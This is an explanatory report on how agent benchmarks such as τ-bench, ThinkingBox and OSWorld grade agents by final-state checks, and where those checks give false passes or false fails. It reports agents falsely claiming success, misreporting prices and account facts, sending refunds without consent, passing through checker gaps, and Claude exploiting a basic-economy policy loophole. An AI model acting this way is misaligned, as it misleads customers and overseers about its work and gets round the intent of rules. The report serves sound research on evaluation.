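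One false pass came from a task that asked the agent to copy a folder tree and put a placeholder file in every empty folder. Eight folders needed a placeholder, but the checker looked in only five. Claude's invented examples hadn't revealed the gap because the one about placeholders left out all eight, which the checker could detect by looking in five. GLM-5.2 then produced a copy with placeholders in those five folders but not in the other three.

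Repairing this checker took three lines of code. The model compared the faulty copy with a correct one from the stronger agent, wrote new test cases from the differences and added the missing folders. The same procedure repaired the other two checkers with false passes. But the team knew which checkers to repair only because the hand-written ones had rejected the states they passed. Li, Yuksel and colleagues also considered a substitute that needs no reference: flagging any state from the weaker agent that passes but differs from the stronger agent's accepted state. This would have flagged all three false passes, but also 10 of the 18 correct states, since good solutions often differ.

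The method worked less well on databases. The team obtained checkers for 18 of 21 PostgreSQL tasks, and those checkers agreed with the reference on 115 of 120 invented states. For the other three tasks, the snapshot that the checker could read didn't adequately represent the conditions for success, so no revision by the model could have fixed the problem.

### Strictness, tolerance and effort

A designer has to decide how strict the check should be, how many alternative solutions it should accept and how much work to put into each task. An exact match is strict and needs no separate list of forbidden changes, but the designer has to word the instructions so that only one ending is correct. Assertions accept more endings but require the designer to anticipate everything that could go wrong. Adding a correct list of allowed changes makes the check strict while still accepting several endings.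 Writing that list requires detailed knowledge of both the valid solutions and the software. Lu and colleagues say that writing milestones for ToolSandbox took many iterations, and that this limits how far the benchmark can grow.

The τ²-bench generator reduces the work per task by reusing its functions across thousands of combinations. This works for phone faults because the designers can switch each one on and off independently. It would be harder for rearranging a customer's family holiday, because each change affects the price and rules of the next.

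For a simulated database with predictable tools and a detailed policy, an exact match is usually the better starting point because its mistakes are easier to find. When it wrongly fails an agent, someone has a reason to investigate, but people seldom investigate the passes that a missing assertion produces. The designer can then relax the match for particular fields, such as the wording of a message, as valid alternatives turn up. Exact matching is mostly unavailable for ordinary desktop and phone software, so the assertions need testing. The folder example suggests that one way to test them is to start from a correct final state, break one requirement at a time, and confirm that the check fails every broken version.

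## What does a state check reveal that the conversation and the tool calls do not?

Sarah Martinez, a simulated customer in ThinkingBox's retail domain, asks for the status of a ticket she opened. The agent finds her account through an order number and correctly tells her that the ticket about her missing package is open and urgent. She replies that this answers her question, and no tool has returned an error. The trial still scores 0 because the shop's policy requires the agent to put such a ticket on hold while the carrier investigates, and the agent never did.

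Someone reading this conversation would have to know the policy well enough to notice a missing tool call. In the database, the same failure appears as a field that contains "open" instead of "hold".

Final-state checks have other claimed advantages besides catching omissions, though the evidence for them is uneven. Yao and colleagues describe their check as objective and fast to compute, and say it leaves the agent free to talk and look things up in any way. Li and colleagues also stress that such checks catch side effects.

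### Failures that look finished

Li and colleagues also used the 79,853 failed ThinkingBox trials, out of 121,680 in total, to measure how many failures simpler graders would have missed. They applied three deliberately weak tests to the failed trials, each adding a condition to the one before:

| Weak test | Failed trials that pass it |
|---|---|
| The agent's final message contains the completion marker and no question | 84.86% |
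| The agent also made at least one state-changing tool call | 80.88% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67.24% |

Even the strictest of these tests would accept two-thirds of the failures. The tests can easily miss the wrong values and extra records that the database comparison exposed. An agent that creates a duplicate ticket has made a valid call and received a normal response, so neither the agent's manner nor the tool's reply reveals the mistake.

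These figures measure disagreement between graders, not the accuracy of the state check. The benchmark's verdict determines which trials count as failures, so if an answer key is wrong, a correct trial is included in the 79,853 failures and its clean ending counts against the weak tests. The comparison also leaves out successful trials, so it doesn't show how many of those the weak tests would reject.

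A closer reading of the tool calls would catch more. When Li and colleagues sorted failures by fixed rules, an average of 79.9 percent of failures across 14 models contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In one such failure, a bank employee named Daniel Wright asks for write access to an internal application. He already has read-only access, so the tool refuses to add a second entry, but the agent tells him it has updated his access. The log shows the error, and the database comparison also shows that both the new access record and a required support ticket are missing.

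A grader shouldn't fail every trial that has a tool error. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.68 tool errors per trial but passed 66.5 percent of its trials, so it presumably recovered from many of them. The easiest way to tell whether an agent recovered is to check whether the final state includes the right change.

### Claims of success

Daniel's agent failed and, worse, left him believing that he had the access. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined false claims of success in 9,876 recorded τ²-bench trials by eight models, taken from Sierra's public leaderboard. Of the 1,730 trials that failed, 36 percent ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action. Another 44 percent ended with an admission of failure, a transfer to a human or an unanswered request for confirmation, and the rest were unclear.

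False claims made up 45 percent of the failures in the airline domain and 47 percent in retail, but only 3 percent in telephone support. The customer in telephone support has a simulated phone and can see whether the service has returned, which may discourage unfounded claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the benchmark has only one such domain. The share of failures involving false claims also varied by model, from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

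Advani identified the claims by searching the closing messages for wording such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled". Human labels agreed with the search on 91.5 percent of a sample of 200. But the search doesn't compare a message with the records, so an agent that made only one of two requested changes, and truthfully reported that one, could count as making a false claim.

AppWorld agents record "success" or "fail" in a status field, so there is no need to interpret their prose. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs by older models, including only agent designs that sometimes reported failure and excluding runs with no status. The agents had recorded success in 75.8 percent of these failed runs.

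Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) report an even higher rate in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* A harness is the software around a model that supplies plans, manages its tools or checks its work. With a minimal harness, six models made 235 runs on 16 τ²-bench retail tasks. Of these runs, 58.3 percent ended as complete but left the wrong final state, and 37.9 percent ended correctly.

The 58.3 percent is a share of all runs, whereas Advani's figures are shares of failures. As a share of failures, it would be about 94 percent, twice Advani's retail figure. Much of that gap probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues define a claim of completion. They count any run that the agent or the simulated user ended normally, which could include runs where the agent apologised and gave up. The 58.3 percent is therefore better evidence that wrong runs end normally than that agents lie about them.

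Both studies also tested whether a language model could spot the failures without access to the database. Zhang and colleagues had each model review up to the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters. In retail, the models rejected 83 of 137 wrong runs (61 percent) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17 percent). In the smaller airline experiment, they again rejected 61 percent of the wrong runs, but also 7 of the 17 correct ones.

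Advani gave judge models a harder task, separating false claims of success from real successes. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. None of the five models scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts, although most prompts included the tool calls as well as the conversation. Giving the judges the benchmark's own task specification didn't help much either. They tended to believe confident closing messages. The conversation therefore helps a reviewer find failures that the agent admits or leaves visibly unresolved, but it helps much less when the agent confidently claims success.

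A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. But Advani trained it on trials labelled by the state check, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. A company could use such a classifier to choose conversations for human review, but would first need reliable labels from similar work.

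### Lookups and writes

Final-state checks ignore how an agent gathered its information. This would be a weakness if unusual lookups were a good sign of failure.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, provides some evidence on this. The researchers compared runs on τ-bench with a successful reference run for each task. (They also corrected the benchmark's tasks in a separate release.) For each run, they calculated how far the number of write actions and the number of read actions each differed from the reference. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each difference changed the odds of success.

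For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing write action multiplied the odds of success by 0.04, and each extra or missing read action multiplied them by 0.81. If an agent would otherwise succeed 75 percent of the time (odds of 3 to 1), one extra or missing write would reduce its chance to about 11 percent, while one extra or missing read would reduce it to about 71 percent. Across three models and both domains, the odds ratios ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 for writes and from 0.81 to 0.99 for reads. Three of the six effects for reads were not statistically significant.

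The result for writes follows partly from how τ-bench scores runs. An extra write usually makes the final database differ from the ground-truth state, which fails the run, whereas a read can't change the database. The regression therefore can't by itself show that write errors matter more to customers.

The small effect of reads is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed. Lookups change nothing themselves, but an agent that skips them might choose the wrong flight, and one that repeats them might be confused, so both could fail more often. The regression showed only a weak tendency of this kind, which means a grader that penalised every departure from a reference list of calls would mostly penalise harmless differences. However, the regression counted actions without considering their content, so it doesn't show that every lookup is unnecessary, and it can't detect a write with the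 wrong arguments if the total number of writes is right.

Whether an agent is free to choose its method also depends on how the check is written. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an OSWorld-Verified script that failed an agent for using shell commands instead of the graphical interface, even though the agent had completed the task.

### Programs and model judges

A deterministic program gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same final state. It is objective in that sense, but its verdict can still be wrong. Testing its accuracy requires an outside reference, usually human judgment.

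*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four graders with human labels on τ²-bench. The benchmark's own scoring had a weighted agreement of 0.818 with the human verdicts on whether the agent had done the task correctly, compared with 0.568 for a rule that passes every run. A model judge passed 39.9 percent of the runs that people had failed and failed only 1.8 percent of those they had passed. These results support the state check over that judge, though its agreement with people was well short of perfect. None of the graders did better than a rule that always answers "compliant" on whether the agent had followed the policy, a question the human annotators also found hard.

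Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, compared three automated graders on computer tasks, using each benchmark's official state check as the reference. One was a model judge that received the instruction and the final screenshot. Another was a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once on the machine. The third, VeriCUA, is a model that inspects the screen, files and databases in several steps and may abstain. The table gives the false-pass rate, meaning the share of officially failed runs that each grader passed:

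| Benchmark | Model judge | Model-written script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

The script could read the machine's state, but its false-pass rate was about as high as the screenshot judge's. Access to the state helps only if the grader looks in the right place and tests the right condition. On ScienceBoard in particular, scripts written without first inspecting the application could query the wrong location. VeriCUA's rates look better partly because it abstained on 18 to 30 percent of runs, which Sun and colleagues count as fails.

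When VeriCUA could inspect only the screen on AndroidWorld, it reached a decision on 45 percent of the runs. When it could also read files and application databases, it reached a decision on 82 percent, and false passes stayed at 3 out of 41. In one run, the task called for a single video and the agent recorded three. The model judge and the script both passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

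The official checks make mistakes too. Sun and colleagues report that in about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes on OSWorld, the agent had succeeded and the official check was wrong. Reclassifying those 18 runs would lower VeriCUA's false-pass rate from 13.9 percent to roughly 5 percent. An error rate measured against a state check therefore includes the check's errors, which make up a larger share of the total as the other grader improves.

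Many web tasks take place on live sites whose databases a benchmark can't read, so a judge is the only option. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested judges for such tasks against human labels. On 140 runs, the WebVoyager benchmark's judge had a false-pass rate of 45 percent with GPT-4o. Switching to the stronger GPT-5.2 lowered that rate to 10 percent, but the share of successful runs that the judge rejected rose from 24 to 44 percent.

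The team's own Universal Verifier writes separate criteria for each task and selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It passed 1 percent of the failed runs in this set and 8 percent in a second set of 106, but rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in both. In the second set, it agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6 percent of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. People also miss failures in long recordings, so human labels aren't a perfect reference either.

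Some judges do much better. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports a human audit of a judge on tasks in 16 applications. Of 480 runs that the judge accepted, people considered 475 fully successful and five partly successful. Among another 480 runs, the judge had rejected 25 full successes. Error rates evidently vary among model judges, and a good result on one set of tasks is weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on another.

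Comparing two hashes in a state check needs no language model, whereas VeriCUA used about 39,200 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 97 seconds per AndroidWorld run. At that rate, grading the 121,680 ThinkingBox trials would take nearly five billion tokens. The conversation review that Zhang and colleagues tested added less than a cent per run, but it missed 39 percent of the wrong retail runs. Most of a state check's cost comes from the hours people spend writing and testing it before the first trial. That work makes sense for a task that agents will attempt thousands of times, but rarely for a request that someone will make once.

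## When does the check pass an agent that did not do the job?

A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight and refund a ticket that turns out to be non-refundable. A good agent looks up the booking, reads the fare conditions and explains why it has to refuse, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that never answers the customer also leaves the database unchanged, so τ-bench gives both a reward of 1. The silent agent's reward is a false pass because the agent did not do the job properly.

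In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues found this case while auditing ten agent benchmarks. To measure its effect, they tested an agent that ends every task immediately without doing anything. It scored 38 percent on the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o (35 percent), and 6.0 percent on the shop tasks. Its pass^k is the same at every k because it does nothing on every trial.

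### When nothing should change

The 38 percent corresponds to 19 of the 50 airline tasks, and the 6.0 percent to about 7 of the 115 shop tasks. The answer keys for these tasks contain no write actions and no facts that the agent must mention. Such tasks are useful for catching agents that give in to an insistent customer and cancel a ticket against the policy. But an agent that correctly refuses, one that says nothing, and one that gets confused but happens to leave the records unchanged all pass.

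A competent agent probably earns most of these passes by refusing properly, so 38 percent is an upper limit on false passes of this kind, and the true figure may be much lower. These tasks still affect how to read a score. An agent that scores 60 percent on the airline tasks has passed 30 of the 50, but those might include all 19 that an agent can pass by doing nothing and only 11 of the other 31.

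*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes such passes in tests of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, with four trials per task. In one airline task, Raj Sanchez asks to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia, which the policy doesn't allow. Kimi opened three of his five reservations, mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the one he meant, and gave the wrong reservation number when it transferred him to a human agent. It passed because it hadn't cancelled anything.

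In another task, Liam Khan wants to move three passengers to business class for less than $1,000 extra. Mistral quoted a new total of $1,197, but that was the price for one passenger, and the real total was $3,591. The simulated user accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, and Mistral never made the change. Under the answer key, the booking should stay unchanged because the upgrade exceeds his budget, so the trial passed. A real customer would have left believing that he had three business-class seats.

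One remedy is to write tasks in which even a refusal changes the records. Li and colleagues had reviewers verify that the check for every ThinkingBox task rejects an agent that does nothing. This is why Sarah Martinez's simple question about her ticket also required the agent to put the ticket on hold. However, the score then depends partly on clerical work. An agent that refuses a refund for the right reason but gives the ticket the wrong status scores 0.

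An easier measure, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues also recommend, is to publish the score of a do-nothing agent next to those of the models. This doesn't remove any false passes, but it shows readers how high an agent can score without doing anything. In its code repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the team also announces a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from reaching 38 percent. The original scorer still had the problem in September 2026, when *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested it and found that an empty conversation passed 5 of the 115 shop tasks, slightly fewer than in the earlier audit.

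### Saying everything at once

Zhu, Jin and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs all the data. It scored 40 percent on the airline tasks and 9.6 percent on the shop tasks. The string search doesn't penalise extra text, so an agent that lists every record passes the search for any required fact that the database contains.

Outputting everything gained only one more airline task and about four more shop tasks than silence did, so nearly all of the 40 percent comes from tasks with an empty answer key. It rarely works by itself because most tasks also require a write action. It also fails when the agent has to calculate the answer, as with the two savings that Mei Davis asked for.

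The weakness matters more when an agent makes the writes correctly but is vague about the rest. If the required string is "4", almost any message that contains a price or an order number may match. The search also ignores negation, so "the refund is not $54.04" counts as stating that the refund is $54.04. WebArena uses a similar search for some tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimate that this search, together with a model judge whose accuracy nobody had properly tested, inflated WebArena results by 1.4 to 5.2 percent.

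Task writers can require longer strings, or answers that the agent has to work out. They can also compare the agent's whole answer with the correct one, instead of searching the response for the correct string. This would fail an agent that lists every possible answer, but it would also fail one that puts the right number in a polite sentence, unless the grader allowed for extra words and equivalent phrasing. Having the agent enter its answer in a separate field would avoid this problem but make the conversation less natural.

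### Rules that leave no trace

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that r = 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful episode. In their example, an agent issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and can still pass, because the database doesn't record confirmation.

*PROBE* (2026), which presents a method for auditing agents, distinguishes capability success, where the final state matches the request, from operational policy compliance, where the whole run follows the rules on tool use, disclosure, confirmation and privacy. An agent can reach the requested final state while breaking those rules. For example, a customer named James Taylor asks for a nonstop flight, with the price difference refunded to a travel certificate. In one run that Cao and colleagues examined, Kimi offered this and he confirmed, but the software rejected the certificate. Kimi then sent the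 $414 refund to his gift card without asking him. The databases matched because the answer key happened to specify the gift card.

Cao and colleagues counted such cases by multiplying the τ-bench reward by six further yes-or-no scores. These scores cover whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to do, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. GPT-5 judged all six from the transcript, the policy and the answer key. Cao and colleagues call a run that passes τ-bench but fails any of the six a "corrupt success".

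| Model and domain | Passes τ-bench | Also passes all six | Share of passes reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi under the original scoring but lower under the stricter scoring. Pass^k also falls under the stricter scoring, because a task counts only if the agent passes every trial.

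The team inspected all 131 reclassified airline runs by hand and agreed with the judge, GPT-5, on 124. Dropping the other seven would lower the airline shares by only about two to four percentage points. But the team inspected only runs that GPT-5 had flagged, so this check doesn't measure how many violations it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and it has the fewest violations in the table. It may well be the most careful of the three, but the same pattern would appear if it overlooked its own mistakes.

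The six scores also count every violation equally. Kimi lost a pass because it said that a basic economy ticket cannot be modified but did not mention that the customer could upgrade the cabin. This is a poor answer, but much less harmful than a refund sent to the wrong place. Cao and colleagues suggest that future work weight violations by risk.

A narrower definition gives much lower rates. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) checked τ²-bench airline runs against policy rules written as code. Among passing runs, 1 of 152 broke a rule in one set and 10 of 189 did in another. The paper's explanation is that a forbidden write action usually makes the final database wrong, so the run has already failed. The rate still depends on the agent. When a smaller model, Gemma-4-26B, ran with no safeguards, 17 of 98 passing runs broke a rule.

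The two sets of results are compatible. Rules written as code mostly concern actions, and a state check alone catches many forbidden actions. Cao and colleagues also counted what the agent said. In the airline domain, actions or decisions that broke the policy made up 24 to 35 percent of the violations, depending on the model. False statements about the policy or the data made up 35 percent for GPT-5, 55 percent for Mistral and 65 percent for Kimi.

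The check can't detect some mistakes because the simulated software never stores the relevant detail. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found this fault in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in their data. AgentDojo's tool for renting a car accepts an end time and repeats it in the success message, but doesn't save it. An agent that enters the wrong end time therefore leaves the same final state as one that enters the right one. Designers can easily find such gaps by changing one argument at a time and checking whether the database changes too.

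### Checking the event log

The event log, which records messages and tool calls, may still show that an agent broke a rule about consent or order. *MANTRA* (2026) generates tests for this log from a policy. A test can require a call with particular arguments, forbid a call, or require one event to come before another. For Mia Li's reservation, a test might require the agent to look up the booking before cancelling it. These tests are deterministic, so they run without a model judge.

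They work only if the log contains the evidence in a form a program can read. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, measured how much this matters. They proposed that companies deposit money to compensate users when an agent breaks a rule. For this to work, a program must be able to establish the violation from the log. They tested the proposal on airline and retail runs from τ³-bench by two small models, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

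Three language models labelled each run by majority vote, and their labels matched those of human annotators on 27 of 30 sampled runs. By these labels, 123 of GLM's 164 runs and 151 of Qwen's 163 contained at least one violation. These figures include runs that failed the benchmark's check, so they aren't false-pass rates. With the ordinary log, the program caught 16 percent of GLM's violating runs and 19 percent of Qwen's. It missed most of the rest because the customer's permission appeared only in the chat.

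Hua and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for requesting permission, which saved the customer's answer as a structured record. The program now caught 63 percent of GLM's violating runs and 58 percent of Qwen's, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 53 clean runs. This is a large improvement, but the tool changes the agent that the benchmark is testing, because an agent with such a tool may ask for permission more reliably than one that has to remember the rule.

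Someone also has to decide which steps are compulsory. Two developers of *PolicyGuide*, a method for steering agents through a workflow, listed the required steps for τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks. The list covers identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault before changing anything, getting consent, making corrections in the right order and testing the result. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that a standard agent both reached the right outcome and followed every applicable step in only 17.5 percent of 160 runs. With the new method, the figure was 56.2 percent.

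A missed step matters if it exposes a customer's account, but much less if the agent only guessed the fault correctly before finishing the diagnosis. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) shows how strict checks for missed steps can be. Its auditing tool, AgentPex, found that a τ²-bench airline run had reached the correct final state, but flagged the agent for not looking up the reservation again after cancelling it. That step came from a plan AgentPex had predicted. A second lookup is sensible when tools can fail silently, but failing every agent that skips it would again reject good work for taking a different route.

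### Right records, wrong story

In a run that Cao and colleagues also examined, Omar Rossi asked to upgrade a basic economy ticket. The agent, Mistral, told him the difference was $69, and he agreed to pay that from his gift card. When the agent made the upgrade, the airline's software deducted $209. The reward was still 1 because the reservation, passenger and payment method all matched the ground-truth state.

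A required disclosure, meaning a fact that the agent's messages must contain, would solve only part of the problem, though it would be easy to add because τ-bench already has the string search. If the check had required "209" in Omar's case, the agent would still have passed, because it mentioned $209 after it had taken the money. The check would have to require the right sum before he agreed, and ideally reject the wrong one as well. An agent can say something false about almost anything, and a list of required facts can cover only the few statements that its author anticipates.

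Kimi changed Aarav Garcia's booking to the right flights, but told him three times that an 11 p.m. flight departed at 5 p.m. In another run, GPT-5 looked up a customer named Mei Brown and saw that she had regular membership. Brown insisted that she was a Gold member, and the agent described her as one in its summary for the human colleague taking over. The database was unchanged, as the answer key required, but a colleague who trusted the summary might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

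In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) measured how often agents attach false details to the item they have chosen. For example, an agent might pick one flight but give another's departure time, present something the customer asked for as a feature of the flight, or contradict what its own tools returned. The researchers analysed runs by four open models in three τ³-bench domains and looked separately at the runs that had completed the task correctly.

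Among these correct runs, the share with at least one such error ranged from zero for Llama-3.3-70B in retail to 32.0 percent for Mixtral-8x7B in the airline domain. Most of the twelve combinations of model and domain were below 8 percent. Some rates are based on few successful runs, such as the 17.1 percent for Qwen3-32B in telephone support, which is about 7 of 41 runs. On a separate shopping benchmark the rates were between 29.6 and 55.6 percent, but the team had selected runs with many errors of this kind, so those figures don't show how common the errors usually are. All the rates leave out invented details that the run neither supported nor contradicted, so the share of correct runs with any false statement could be higher.

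ThinkingBox has the same gap on the 477 tasks where it only compares databases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can make the right change in these tasks, misreport it and still pass. For the other 30 tasks, a language model applies a rubric, a set of yes-or-no requirements, to the final message. Li and colleagues decided against using rubrics for the 477 because every verdict would then depend on a language model, whose judgments can vary.

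That concern is reasonable, especially when an attempt has to satisfy many judgments at once. Suppose a judge applies six requirements and, on each one, wrongly fails 2 percent of clean runs. If these errors are independent, about 11 percent of clean runs will fail at least one requirement. The errors in the six scores that Cao and colleagues use probably aren't independent, but the more requirements a rubric has, the more good runs will fail. A judge may also miss violations. None of the graders in the comparison described earlier did better on policy compliance than a rule that always answers "compliant".

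A rubric is therefore most useful when it covers a few facts that the customer will act on, such as the price, the departure time and whether the change was made. The judge can compare each of these with what the tools returned, which is easier than deciding whether the whole conversation was satisfactory. It needs to read only the runs that passed the state check, because a failed run scores 0 whatever the agent said. This limits the expense, and the judge's mistakes can add false fails but not false passes. Catching runs that mislead the customer matters even more if the score is also a training reward, because the agent otherwise gets the full reward for them.

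## When does the check fail an agent that did the job?

A state check can also produce a false fail, where an agent serves the customer properly but gets a reward of 0. In some tasks the ground-truth state is wrong, and an agent can match it only by breaking the policy. Other tasks are ambiguous, and the agent interprets them differently from the person who wrote the ground truth. Occasionally an agent reaches an acceptable outcome that nobody foresaw.

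### Answer keys that break the rules

Cuadron and colleagues audited both halves of τ-bench and illustrate the problem with one task from each. In the retail task, a customer wants to exchange a delivered item for the cheapest version available. The shop's policy allows exchanges only for a different option of the same product, but the answer key requires exchanging item 8069050545 for itself, which violates that policy.

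An agent that follows the policy chooses another version, number 3609437808. The order then contains a different item number from the ground-truth state, so the agent scores 0. An agent that exchanges the item for itself scores 1, so the same key also causes false passes. Cuadron and colleagues found the same error in the keys for an e-reader and a pair of boots.

In the airline task, a customer's flight is delayed, but the customer doesn't want to change or cancel the reservation. The policy allows a travel certificate for a delay only after the agent has done one or the other, so a good agent looks up the booking, confirms the facts and offers no compensation. In the answer key, however, the agent issues a $150 certificate. An agent that obeys the policy fails because it leaves the database unchanged, while one that gives in and issues a certificate for that amount passes. Another airline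 task has the same fault with a $50 certificate.

Correcting the key by removing the certificate leaves it with no write actions, so the do-nothing agent from the earlier audit would now pass the task. The corrected key is still better because it no longer rewards breaking the policy, but the task also needs a check that the agent spoke to the customer.

### τ-Bench Verified

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task by hand, corrected the answer keys, added detail to vague instructions and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. They estimate that the faults had limited scores to roughly 70 percent in the airline domain and 92 percent in retail. The retail limit may be higher because Yao and colleagues had checked those tasks with repeated trial runs.

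The team then ran three models on both versions. Each figure below is an average over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, Verified | Retail, original | Retail, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 had the lowest airline score of the three models on the original tasks and the highest on the corrected ones. The faults in the original tasks lowered the models' scores by different amounts, about 34 points for GPT-5 and about 9 for Qwen3, so the original ranking was misleading as well as the scores.

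The increases don't measure false fails exactly. A more detailed instruction can also make a task easier, because the simulated user gives clearer answers. And some of the listed corrections (24 for airline and 18 for retail) couldn't have changed any score under a final-state check. One lets the agent cancel two orders in either sequence, but the database ends up the same both ways. Another removes an unnecessary call to the calculator, which doesn't change the database.

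At least one correction looks doubtful. A customer says someone approved his cancellation over the phone. Under the original key, the agent should only look up the reservation, but under the new one it should cancel, on the grounds that it should act on the prior approval. If the agent has only the customer's word for that approval, the original key seems right to me as a test of whether an insistent customer can persuade the agent to cancel.

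*τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton's agent reliability dashboard, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems in their grading or specification. The page links to the SABER paper, which lists the same number of airline corrections, so the count probably comes from that audit and is not independent confirmation. The companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, drops those 24 tasks and bases the dashboard's main results on the other 26, where agents score considerably higher. The faults in the excluded tasks include wrong passenger details, cancellations that the policy forbids, and requests for dates already in the past.

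Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) also filtered the benchmark for a study of how agents recover from confusing requests. They kept 27 of the 50 airline tasks, close to Princeton's number, but only 71 of the 115 retail tasks. Removing faulty tasks is quicker than repairing them, but with 26 tasks left, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of the score.

Sierra says in its τ³-bench announcement that it has repaired faulty tasks in the airline, retail and telephone-support domains by correcting wrong expected actions, resolving ambiguities and tightening the evaluation criteria. It credits Amazon's audit especially, and also contributions from Anthropic and others. The announcement doesn't give a total. A mirrored copy of the software's README, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking domains, and EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, the documentation for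 a separate testing tool, repeats that figure. One task may need several fixes, so this isn't a count of faulty tasks.

### Which credit card?

Suppose a simulated customer has instructions to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file. The agent may choose one or ask which she means. Asking is better, but her instructions don't contain the answer, so the customer has to invent one. Either card would pay the same amount for the same flight, but the answer key contains the identifier of only one, so the check fails an agent that uses the other.

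A hash comparison gives no partial credit. The reservation includes the card's identifier, so using the other card scores 0, the same as booking the wrong flight. If the choice of card is effectively random, an agent that would otherwise complete the task 90 percent of the time will pass only 45 percent of the time.

Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions to be under-specified. In their example, the instruction doesn't say which credit card to use. If the annotator always chose the first card on the list, a model that also tends to choose the first card would have an advantage unrelated to customer service.

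Other cases involve details that the customer might not notice. The tool for cancelling an order requires a reason, and some keys accepted only "no longer needed" or only "ordered by mistake" when either was reasonable. One booking included free bags, and the key required the agent to register none, although registering three was equally valid. ThinkingBox has the same weakness. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), which tests agents on it, notes that a correct decision fails if the agent records it with nonstandard field values.

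Some of these differences would matter in a real company. A customer might need a business expense on one card and not the other, and an agent that guesses which card to use without asking has made a mistake. But the final state would be the same if the agent had asked and the customer had chosen that card.

### An upgrade that nobody expected

Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a failed τ²-bench task as an example of good problem-solving. A distressed customer wants to move his basic economy flight by two days. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on these tickets, so the correct response in the benchmark is to refuse.

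But the policy also says that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights", and it allows flight changes on the other classes of ticket. Claude's solution was to upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights. The answer key did not include this outcome, so the attempt failed the check.

Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and says in a later engineering guide that Claude found a better solution for the user than the evaluation expected. There is a good case for this view, since the written policy permits each step and the customer pays for the upgrade. Cuadron and colleagues also list the same route as compliant in another airline task, where the agent upgrades a basic economy ticket to economy and then moves the customer to a nonstop flight. An agent can't reasonably be expected to know that the same route is correct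 in only one of the two tasks.

The system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, more cautiously describes the upgrade as a loophole that conflicts with the apparent intent of the policy. In some cases Claude also planned to downgrade the ticket again after changing the flight. The system card reports a second loophole, in which Claude cancelled the reservation and booked a new one with the desired dates. Claude's reasoning suggested that sympathy was a motive, and included the remark "This is heartbreaking" when a customer needed to travel after a death in the family.

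An airline might well object, because it sells basic economy on the condition that the flights stay fixed, and that condition is hard to enforce if an agent looks for a way around it whenever a customer is upset. The objection is strongest when the agent downgrades the ticket afterwards, since the customer then has the same cheap fare on a different day. But a customer who pays for a better ticket and keeps it has arguably bought the right to change flights.

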